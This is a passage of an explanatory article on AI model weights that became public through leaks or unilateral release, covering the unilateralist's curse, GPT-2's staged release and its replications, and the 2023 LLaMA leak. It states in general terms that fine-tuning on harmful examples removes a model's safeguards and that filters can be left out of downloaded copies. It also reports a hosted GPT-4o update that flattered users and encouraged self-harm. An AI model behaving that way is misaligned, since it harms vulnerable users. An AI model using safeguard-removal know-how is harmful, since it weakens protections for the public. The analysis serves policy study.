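# Leaked and unilaterally released AI model weights: why they cannot be recalled, and who can modify them

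## What a copy of the weights allows, and why one releaser is enough

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the file and a powerful enough computer can run or change the model without asking the company that made it. Some companies keep the file on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Others publish it for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight" even if the company doesn't publish its training data and code.

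Weights can also become public through a leak, in which someone publishes them without the owner's authorisation. The term "unilateral release" is broader and covers any case in which one holder decides to publish weights without the agreement of others affected. It includes a company publishing its own model lawfully and for good reasons. Known cases run from 2019, when the American company OpenAI at first held back its text generator GPT-2, to 2026, when Kimi K3, a Chinese model close to the strongest of its day, became public. In each case, one party could decide for everyone else whether the weights became public. How many people could then use the model to cause harm is a separate question from how many would want to.

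### Weights, fine-tuning and compressed copies

The policy report *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes weights as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. A language model converts text into numbers and multiplies them by its weights through many layers to produce a probability for each possible next word. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that those probabilities fit the training text better. When training ends, the weights contain all the model's capabilities, as well as its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which developers usually add in the last stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review to which more than 100 experts contributed, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A person who downloads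 the weights gets the finished model for little more than the price of the disk space.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. It costs far less than the original training because it starts from weights that already work. Developers use it to adapt a model to tasks such as legal drafting or working in a minority language. It can also remove safeguards if someone trains the model on examples of harmful requests being answered until it stops refusing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make the work onerous. The difficulty depends partly on what the model originally learned, because fine-tuning restores a suppressed ability more easily than it teaches a missing one. Bengio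 and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data resisted malicious fine-tuning ten times better than defences added afterwards.

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the fast memory of one or more processors. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, several times what a home graphics card holds. But anyone who has the weights can round each one to fit in half a byte, which shrinks the file to 35 gigabytes with some loss of quality, and can then publish the compressed copy. The largest models are still too big for home equipment. A trillion weights at half a byte each fill 500 gigabytes, which requires a server that most people would have to rent. So having the weights doesn't always mean being able to use them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of release decisions, accounts for this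 with a separate delay between publication and when a given kind of actor can use the AI model.

### Hosted models and downloaded copies

With a hosted model, the company runs the weights on its own machines, and the customer sends a request and receives an answer. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces (some of which let customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers), to weights, data and code free of any restriction. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the critical boundary at the point where the public can obtain the weights. Up to that point, the owner can repair the model, monitor its use and switch it off.

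Casper and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could only have issued a better version and urged people to switch. The filters that companies use to screen requests and answers are separate programs that run alongside the model, so a person with a downloaded copy can leave them out.

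Attackers still get past the safeguards of hosted models at a high rate, according to Bengio and colleagues. But the owner of a hosted model can learn of an attack and respond to it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model usually never hears of it. Commey lists some drawbacks of hosting, including that the provider may see everything users type and may exclude people by price or eligibility rules. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats open weights as the only form in which an AI can truly be its user's property, but concedes that they end any chance of keeping criminals from using the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts the distribution of power among the benefits of open weights, and warns that some models might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them closed. Open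 weights make users independent for the same reason that they take control away from developers, so arguments about open release are seldom settled by proving that one side is mistaken about how the technology works.

### What "irreversible" means

People on both sides of the debate call the release of weights irreversible. Bengio and colleagues use the word to mean that no one can withdraw all existing copies. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the files they host, which makes a copy harder to find and significantly hinders many casual malicious users. Motivated people can still get one if somebody has stored the file privately or posted it elsewhere.

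An attempted recall has some effect, but it cannot undo the release. The effect depends on how early the recall comes and who would otherwise have misused the model. It may discourage a bored teenager, but it will hardly hinder an organised group. A government could later ban possession of the weights, but its officers would still have to find the copies, which look like any other large files. A correction also doesn't spread the way the original did, because anyone who has built a product on the published version keeps its flaws until they choose to replace it.

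In weighing harms and benefits, Commey counts the loss from irreversibility separately from the continuing harm of ordinary misuse. The default settings make this loss greater than zero for open release and zero for hosted access. Commey adds that hosted access can also bring one-time losses, for instance if intruders compromise the provider or a government captures it. Theft would make a hosted model public or semi-public with no preparation. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they doubted that current data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

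A company that withholds its weights can publish them later, but it cannot recall them once they are published. If several parties hold the same weights, or could each build an equivalent model, the outcome depends on the party most willing to publish.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied this kind of situation in general terms in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits, but practically nobody had. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly remarking that a few could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin meant no harm, but he was more optimistic about rabbits than his neighbours were, and his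 decision alone was enough to introduce them.

The model behind the example is simple. There are N agents, all of whom want what is best for everyone. Each can carry out some act alone. The act has a true value that none of them knows, so each forms an estimate, which is the true value plus a random error. Each acts if the estimate comes out positive. Suppose the act is in fact harmful, and write p for the chance that any one agent mistakes it for beneficial. The chance that a given agent holds back is 1 − p. If the errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is

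1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each agent is wrong 5% of the time (p = 5%), the harmful act happens 23% of the time with five agents, 64% with 20, and 99% with 100. For a group of 20 to have the same 5% risk as a single agent, each member could err only about once in 390 decisions.

A second version shows where p comes from. Suppose the true value is −1 and the agents' errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An agent wrongly judges the value to be positive if its error exceeds +1, which has a probability of about 16%. For five agents acting separately, the probability that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%. With four agents, it is just under half. None of these agents is careless or biased, and their average estimate will be close to the truth, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate. With five agents, the highest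 estimate exceeds the true value by about 1.16 on average, enough to turn −1 into a small positive number. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates the prize wins it and overpays.

For beneficial acts, the effect is harmless or even useful, since someone will almost certainly see their merit. But if releasing a given model is a bad idea, the curse means that having many well-intentioned holders is poor protection against it. The curse doesn't establish that the release is a bad idea, so it doesn't answer the many defenders of open release who would say it usually does more good than harm.

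### Raising the bar, and the principle of conformity

An agent who understands the problem can correct for it without consulting anyone. The agent's decision makes a difference only if all the others hold back, so the agent should reassess its estimate on the assumption that everyone else has considered the same question and declined. That assumption lowers the estimate, so the agent should act only if the original estimate exceeds some threshold above zero. Bostrom and colleagues worked out the best threshold for a case in which the true values of possible acts follow a normal distribution around zero, with the same spread as the errors in the estimates. That threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

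The table shows several rules applied to five agents, whose errors again have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 is slightly below the best threshold for five agents.

| Rule | A harmful act (value −1) goes ahead | A beneficial act (value +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides alone | 16% | 84% |
| Any of the five may act, on an estimate above 0 | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Any of the five may act, on an estimate above 1 | 11% | 97% |
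| The five take a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All five must consent | under 0.1% | 42% |

The higher threshold removes most of the harm and rarely blocks clearly good acts. It blocks marginally good acts more often, so an act worth +0.2 would go ahead about 70% of the time, down from 99%.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that this calculation is usually impractical, since few people can put a number on the value of a decision, let alone on their own margin of error. They propose a general "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to offset the group's tendency to act too often. Agents might manage this by pooling their evidence and reasoning, or by discounting their own estimates as described above. They might also leave the decision to the group while keeping their private opinion, which the paper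 calls "comply in action, defy in thought". That could mean following existing law or custom, holding a vote, or, where the parties cannot communicate, imagining how a vote would go. The paper's historical model is the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that American microbiologists agreed to in 1974, which lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the following February.

Each method has weaknesses, and some of them matter for AI. Pooling the evidence may itself spread the dangerous information. Deferring to national law creates the same problem among countries, because the country that views the act most favourably will permit it, and a file published in one country is available in all of them. It is also unclear who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, the vote excludes people who never acquired the means because they thought the act was a bad idea. For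 example, a poll of companies able to publish a powerful model would miss everyone who had declined to build one.

### Objections to the remedy

An obvious objection to the principle of conformity is that history seems to favour people who acted alone. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier draft of the same work, acknowledged that under this principle Galileo would appear to have been obliged to keep quiet about heliocentrism. Both versions discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, adds other examples, including Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. It argues that people already face so much pressure to conform that adding a principle of conformity would only slow progress, and it favours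 arguments about specific harms instead.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. They add that the relevant group may be wider than the people able to act, so Ellsberg could have counted the American public among the voters. They also suggest that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse happened to push them in the right direction. But they conceded in the 2013 draft that if the old deference survives, curing the curse alone could leave a society worse off.

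Armstrong gave a better answer in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), which accepted the theory but argued that the curse often does not matter in practice. A chemist with a promising molecule should send it on for testing even if rivals have doubts, because later trials exist to catch mistakes, and markets likewise weed out bad ventures. The curse matters where no later check will catch the error. Armstrong named rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and thought that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would fit all three descriptions. On this view, the historical record is a weak guide to publishing model weights, because it consists largely of acts whose damage other people could contain afterwards. The objection still fully applies to models that can do little harm.

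*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, also a forum post, criticises the assumptions about how agents reason, using a 1998 result on jury voting by Feddersen and Pesendorfer. If everyone followed their first impression, an agent who was alone in wanting to act could infer that all the others had a bad impression, and would hold back. But if everyone holds back for that reason, nobody can infer the others' impressions from their inaction, and each agent has reason to consider their own impression again. The reasoning is stable only if agents with a favourable impression act some of the time. In a group of 15 whose impressions are right 75% of the time, those agents would act about 15% of the time. A harmful act then happens in about 43% of cases without the agents conferring, compared with 99% if they all follow their impressions and under 2% if they confer and vote.

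The 2013 draft also raises the objection that the principle makes it easier for groups to act as one, including groups that should not. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses that would collapse if any of them left. The objection bears directly on a small industry, because a handful of AI companies that agreed to keep their weights private might lift the curse among themselves and also entrench their own position. Whether outsiders should welcome such an agreement would depend on who else had a say in it.

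### Shared errors and single vetoes

Everything so far assumes that the agents err independently, but real agents read the same papers and run the same tests, so their errors may be correlated. If all five agents in the example made exactly the same error, the chance of the harmful act would fall from 58% to 16%, the same as for one agent. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two errors, it would be about 41%. The curse depends on the number of separate judgments, which may be much smaller than the number of holders.

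This is less reassuring than it sounds, because shared errors also weaken the remedy. If a whole profession underestimates a danger, a vote will confirm the mistake. A commenter on the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagined a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from a single guru, so their agreement is about as informative as the guru's opinion alone. Another, on *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse*, said that a bias shared by the entire community is a different and harder problem. The curse comes from the spread of opinion, and conformity reduces the effect of that spread but does not correct an average that is wrong.

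The opposite failure occurs when any one party can block a good act. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the dead if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. Permanent members of the UN Security Council have the same power over resolutions. The mathematics is the same as for the curse, with the sign reversed. The last row of the table shows that when all five parties must consent, an act worth +1 fails 58% of the time. A company that let any member of a review board veto publication would rarely release anything dangerous, but it would also withhold much that was useful. A majority vote avoids both errors fairly well. A board still has a reason to lean towards caution with weights, because it can reverse a mistaken refusal at its next meeting but cannot reverse a mistaken release.

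### Actors with other aims

The curse is a theory about well-meaning people who misjudge, and its remedies all rely on their shared aim. An agent who wants the best for everyone has reason to care that nineteen others think the act harmful, but a person who wants the harm does not, and may even be encouraged to hear that everyone else expects a disaster. He has estimated the consequences correctly and likes them, so neither better information nor a higher threshold would change what he does, and he will not abide by a vote. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) uses "the apocalyptic residual" for the extreme cases, actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Other cases lie in between, such as a firm that profits from publication. It may misjudge the public interest, or may see it clearly and prefer the profit, and the principle of conformity can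 help only with the misjudgment.

The formula still applies. Let p now be the chance that a given holder of the weights has harmful aims and the skill to pursue them, and suppose for illustration that p is one in 10,000. Among 100 holders, the chance that there is at least one such person is about 1%. Among 10,000 it is 63%, and among 100,000 it is over 99.9%. Before publication, the relevant number is how many parties could publish the weights, which is often a handful. After a single release, even a well-intentioned one, it is how many people can run or modify the model, and estimates of that number vary widely.

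These newcomers do not all gain equally, and not all of them are dangerous. Commey argues that withholding weights delays only those who have no other route to a comparable model. A state agency or rich criminal group may be able to steal one, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release, so publication may add little to what it could soon do anyway. Publication can add more for defenders with small budgets, such as the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software. But petty opportunists also lack another route, so they gain nearly all of the new capability as soon as the weights are published.

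## GPT-2 in 2019: a withheld model that others could rebuild

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on 14 February 2019. The model was trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence or two, it could write a coherent page, although OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that a good sample usually took a few tries and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI published a technical paper and a smaller version with 124 million weights, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

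GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards. At half a byte per weight, the full version takes up less than a gigabyte. The case still matters because OpenAI tried to delay the spread of a model that other people knew how to build.

### Why OpenAI held the model back

The announcement listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts and spam as possible misuses. Shevlane's Oxford thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews and describes how worry grew inside the company. Employees passed samples around, and some people advised against a release before the American midterm elections of November 2018. A senior employee recalled sitting in an airport that winter, generating false stories about Theresa May and Brexit, and being startled by how good they had become.

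OpenAI's staff also wanted to set a precedent. They expected progress to continue and thought researchers would find it hard to change their publishing habits if they waited until a model was clearly dangerous. In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about a related design and described writing long, realistic articles as one of its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff concluded that other laboratories were close behind and that OpenAI should speak first. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that some researchers could already reproduce the results, but it hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

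In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted the name "staged release" and published a version with 355 million weights, and on 20 August it published one with 774 million. OpenAI wanted to see how people used each version before deciding on the next. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger versions under legal agreements. OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), noted that every additional partner makes a hack or leak more likely.

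### Connor Leahy's copy

On 6 June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own model of the same size as the withheld GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he promised to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had taught himself machine learning in his spare time, and the project took him about 200 hours and cost him 600 to 800 euros. A Google programme for researchers lent him the processors. He told Shevlane that the computing power was worth about $43,000, and that the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need".

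Leahy had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He then spoke with Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, and two of the model's developers. Clark described how Russia had used disinformation on social media during its annexation of Crimea. After the call, Leahy took the danger more seriously but was still inclined to publish. A call with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that works on the safety of superintelligent AI, changed his mind. Shlegeris granted that releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but he argued that the episode could shape how researchers treat far more powerful systems later, and that nobody should feel pushed to publish a model before they are confident it is safe.

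On 13 June Leahy (2019) announced in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, that he would not publish his model. He stood by most of what he had argued about GPT-2. But he expected that someone would eventually create something truly dangerous, and he wanted the field to have accepted safety norms before then. He thought that if researchers ridiculed colleagues who delayed a release, they would end up competing to take fewer precautions. His decision closely fits Bostrom and colleagues' phrase "comply in action, defy in thought".

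A discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, praised Leahy for inviting objections before acting and called this a way to avoid the unilateralist's curse. One commenter thought he should have emailed OpenAI privately before setting a public deadline. Someone replied that Shlegeris would not have spoken to Leahy without the public post, and Shlegeris confirmed this.

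Leahy's copy was also poor. His *Addendum*, published the same day as his decision, compared it with GPT-2 on standard tests of word prediction, where a lower score is better. His copy scored 44 on one test, against 19 for GPT-2, and 109 on another, against 9. He doubted that it wrote even as well as the smallest version OpenAI had released, though he thought someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model. Another LessWrong commenter called his restraint purely symbolic. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what he or anyone else would have done with a working copy.

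### OpenGPT-2

By then another team had made replication easier. In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a similar model trained to write fake news, along with a detector for its output. They held back the largest version but published the training code. When researchers emailed Rowan Zellers, the lead author, he looked up their names on Google and then sent them the weights. He told Shevlane that withholding such models was more dangerous than releasing them, because defenders would have no defense when attackers built better ones.

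Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer science students at Brown University, adapted Grover's code to build OpenGPT-2. They published it with its weights on 22 August 2019, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that if two master's students with no experience of language modelling could rebuild GPT-2, a great many others could too. They also considered large language models the best available tool for countering text written by such models. A week later Cohen made the same case in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), saying that OpenAI's policy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Shevlane read the test results as showing that OpenGPT-2 was generally a little worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million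 version.

The post put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the project had actually used $500,000 worth, because the pair trained ten models, of which the first was the best. He thought a patient person could have trained the model for under $10,000 by letting a single run continue for more than a month.

Google supplied the computing free, as it had for Leahy. Gokaslan's explanation was that GPT-2 was good advertising for Google's own processors, which for a time were the easiest to train such a model on. He said that Google's team asked the students to release their model quietly because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the Brown project showed that a malicious actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. The students showed that the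 skill was common, but an attacker would still have needed either $10,000 or more for computing or a plausible reason for Google to supply it free. Leahy had found that Google asked for no formal qualifications.

### Who could have published, and what they believed

In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The table lists some of the parties that had trained a comparable or larger model, and their motives as Shevlane reports them.

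| Holder | View of publication | What the holder did in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unsure of the danger, wanted a precedent for caution | Withheld the full model until November |
| Grover's developers | Defenders need the model, and the detector is protection enough | Gave the largest version to researchers, then published it in September |
| Leahy | Mostly in favour, but did not want to break a useful norm | Withheld a weak copy |
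| Gokaslan and Cohen | Others can build it anyway, and defenders need it | Published in August |
| Salesforce | Good for science and for defence | Published a model with 1.6 billion weights in September |
| Hugging Face | Unfair to OpenAI to publish first | Waited for OpenAI |
| AI21 Labs | Danger exaggerated, but OpenAI's caution deserves respect | Published only a small version |
| NVIDIA | Reportedly feared bad publicity | Published the code for a model with 8.3 billion weights, but not the weights |

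Most of these parties held back for a while, including some who thought OpenAI was wrong. That was impressive restraint for a field with no rules on the matter, but it was unlikely to last. Even if each of the seven outside parties had independently been 90% likely to wait for OpenAI, the chance that all seven would wait would have been less than half.

Leahy's restraint had very little practical effect. Even if his copy had been as good as GPT-2, his decision would have delayed public access by only 52 days, from 1 July to the release of OpenGPT-2. Any larger benefit would come from the example he set, which nobody has measured. The Brown students never spoke to OpenAI's policy team, so they had no conversation like the one that made Leahy reconsider. They had emailed technical questions to some of GPT-2's developers but received no reply. Solaiman and colleagues described the same problem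 from OpenAI's side, where staff could seldom find out how far a replication had got because laboratories keep unpublished work private.

The decision to publish depended on more than how safe each party thought GPT-2 was. Several parties relied on an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do without it. OpenAI released its 355-million-parameter version in May partly because many others could already train an equivalent model. The Brown students wrote that their replication was not unique. Grover's developers published their largest model in September, arguing that other large models were already public, and a senior OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the final release. Each of these judgments was reasonable when it was made. But every release lowered the marginal risk of the next, so a group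 of cautious holders could end up publishing everything without any of them deciding that full publication was safe.

All this counts as a curse only if publishing GPT-2 was a mistake, and the evidence of harm is thin.

### What OpenAI found, and whether it had exaggerated

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers by skill and resources into three groups: curious amateurs, programmers able to build a spam tool, and state-sponsored groups. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. People there did discuss misusing GPT-2, apparently because of the press coverage, but most of them understood little about the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no sign that anyone was writing code to misuse the model. It could not observe the most capable groups this way, and it knew that several governments had experimented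 with GPT-2.

OpenAI's partners showed that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the resulting models produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI cited the small gap between the two largest models when it published the full model on 5 November 2019. It also released a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

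OpenAI reported seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far" before its own full model was public, when the nearest equivalent, OpenGPT-2, had been available for only eleven weeks. The finding suggests that the smaller versions did little damage, but it cannot show whether delaying the full model prevented any.

Critics had called the danger overstated from the start, and some dismissed the decision to withhold the model as a publicity stunt. Researchers pointed out that GPT-2 was a modest advance on earlier models, beating the previous record on one standard test by only 0.8 points. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell rated the model highly but called the headline "too dangerous to release" overwrought. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* blamed OpenAI for mixing concerns about GPT-2 with concerns about text generators in general when it briefed journalists. Shevlane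 adds that a laboratory can hardly call its work newly dangerous without also claiming a breakthrough, so colleagues will suspect self-promotion even when the worry is sincere.

On the evidence, the critics were right about GPT-2's direct effects, and Shlegeris had said much the same to Leahy. The argument from precedent is harder to judge. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that staged release did little good for a model so easy to replicate but might give later projects an option they would not otherwise have considered. An early alarm can also make people trust later ones less. Thickstun, in *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, cites GPT-2 as a reason to distrust a later warning from the same company. Clark looked back on the decision in an essay that Willison (2024) summarised in *GPT-2 five years later*. He thought a person could be right about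 a coming danger and still badly wrong about its timing, which makes imagined future risks a poor basis for current policy.

### Diffusion without a leak

Shevlane estimates that staged release kept a model comparable to the full GPT-2 out of malicious actors' reach for about four to seven months. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years, so the delay was long enough to be somewhat useful.

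Better security would not have delayed the replication of GPT-2. A company can reduce the risk of a leak by guarding its computers and limiting its partners, but others can replicate a model without access to the file if they have a description of the method, suitable data and enough computing power. OpenAI had published the method, and the data came from public web pages, so computing power was the main obstacle left. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions.

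As training gets cheaper, more people can build and release a model like the one withheld, even if nobody steals the original. Willison (2024) reported in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that in May 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20. Withholding a given model thus becomes less effective over time, whatever its owner does.

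When developers build a larger model, fewer outsiders can rebuild it. GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, took at least ten times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and Shevlane treats that requirement as a barrier that GPT-2 never had. Outsiders can overcome it if they find the money or the hardware. In July 2020, according to Wikiwand's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a research group that initially aimed to replicate GPT-3.

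## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

By early 2023 EleutherAI had published GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights that fell well short of GPT-3. The public got a model of GPT-3's class through a leak. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had trained a family of language models called LLaMA and was sending the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. A week after Meta announced the models, someone posted the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

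### How the weights became public

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, announced models in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta wanted researchers without large computing budgets to be able to study the faults of language models, such as bias and invented facts. To prevent misuse, it licensed the weights for noncommercial research only and judged applications case by case. Academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply. According to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* code repository, approved applicants would receive a download link by email.

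On Friday 3 March a 4chan user posted a torrent of the models. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone had also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page to add the torrent link, with the stated purpose of saving Meta bandwidth. Meta did not adopt the change, but anyone could read the request. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Willison recalled that people in practice got the weights through that request.

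Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn, described another route in an interview with The Verge on 6 March. After seeing that the torrent would take more than 16 hours, he looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained a working download link, apparently the personal one that Meta had sent to the leaker. Presser used it to download the weights from Meta's own servers and told people online about it. Meta disabled the link within two hours. He then began copying the files to Cloudflare, a hosting company that doesn't charge for downloads, and 90 minutes later his download script worked again. He assumed that thousands of people had used it.

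The notes to that script, *llama-dl*, list a total size of 235 gigabytes, or two bytes for each of the 117 billion weights in the four models, and a torrent download time of about six hours. Presser's shortcut therefore saved people less time than the interview suggests. He didn't think his decision mattered much, since determined hackers could get the files anyway. Several people who held copies of GPT-2 had reasoned about marginal risk in the same way. Presser accepted that giving everyone such tools might become dangerous within the next ten years, but he didn't think it was dangerous yet.

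Presser doubted that the leaker worked for Meta, because the link looked like one issued to an approved applicant. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that Meta refused to answer questions about the leak's origin. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and confirmed that they matched. Presser expected Meta to identify the leaker by checking the link against its list, but this would not have recovered any of the leaked copies.

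Each applicant Meta approved was another person who could publish the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that Meta approved 1,000 people and that each had one chance in a thousand of passing the files on. The chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. Since the leaker's motive is unknown, nobody can tell whether the actual leak was a well-meant misjudgment of the kind Bostrom and colleagues describe or simple disregard for Meta's terms.

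### Meta's attempt at a recall

A Meta spokesperson told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. The statement did not use the word "leak". Meta also said it would continue its open research (Fortune, 2023).

Meanwhile Meta asked websites to remove copies. Accounts of the first requests differ. Vice reported that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had posted a takedown notice about a copy on GitHub and warned users against uploading the weights. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article, described takedown requests sent after users put copies on both GitHub and Hugging Face.

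The best-documented request is Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), a copyright complaint of 20 March against Presser's script. GitHub applied it to 403 repositories, which were Presser's and other users' copies of it. The script only downloaded the weights from elsewhere, so removing it from GitHub did not stop the torrent.

Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reported that the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright. GitHub restored the material, and Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action. It was unclear whether copyright protected the weights, because a training run, not a human author, had produced them. In *LLaMA-7B-HF*, the Hugging Face user Neko-Institute-of-Science offered a converted copy of the smallest model and a torrent of all four sizes. The torrent's name includes the date 4 April, two weeks after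 the notice to GitHub.

### How capable the leaked models were

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports the scores of Meta's models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. The table compares the LLaMA models with other models whose scores appear in the paper.

| Model | Weights | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI, public) | 20 billion | 33.6% |
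| LLaMA | 7 billion | 35.1% |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, hosted) | 175 billion | 43.9% |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 46.9% |
| LLaMA | 33 billion | 57.8% |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 63.4% |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, private) | 70 billion | 67.5% |
| PaLM (Google, private) | 540 billion | 69.3% |
| code-davinci-002 (OpenAI, hosted) | not given | 77.4% |

The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model outperformed GPT-3 with less than a tenth of its weights. Meta had trained small models on more text than usual, which takes more computing power during training but reduces the amount needed to run the finished model. This made the leak matter more, because more people outside research laboratories could run the models.

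GPT-3 was nearly three years old when LLaMA leaked. The largest LLaMA model came close to Chinchilla and PaLM but was well behind OpenAI's best model, and OpenAI widened the gap on 14 March by releasing GPT-4. So none of the leaked models was at the frontier in March 2023, though the largest was closer to it than any other model the public could download.

How much the leak improved on earlier public models depends on the comparison. BLOOM, published in 2022, had about 175 billion weights but was weaker than LLaMA. Presser was therefore wrong when he told The Verge that the largest public language model until then had 20 billion. Google's Flan-T5-XXL, also public, scored 55.1% on MMLU with 11 billion weights, but it had been trained on instructions and the basic LLaMA models had not. When Meta briefly fine-tuned its largest LLaMA on instructions, its score rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. If both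 models are compared after instruction training, the leak raised the best public score by about 14 points.

The leak also saved people a lot of money. Touvron and colleagues reported about a million processor-hours for the largest model, which would cost about $2 million at the $2 hourly rental price Presser quoted. Developing the whole family took 2,048 processors for roughly five months, which would cost about $15 million at the same price, or about 300 times the cost of training OpenGPT-2. Meta had used only publicly available data and described the mixture in its paper, but few hobbyists could have repeated the work.

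### Laptops, Alpaca and Vicuna

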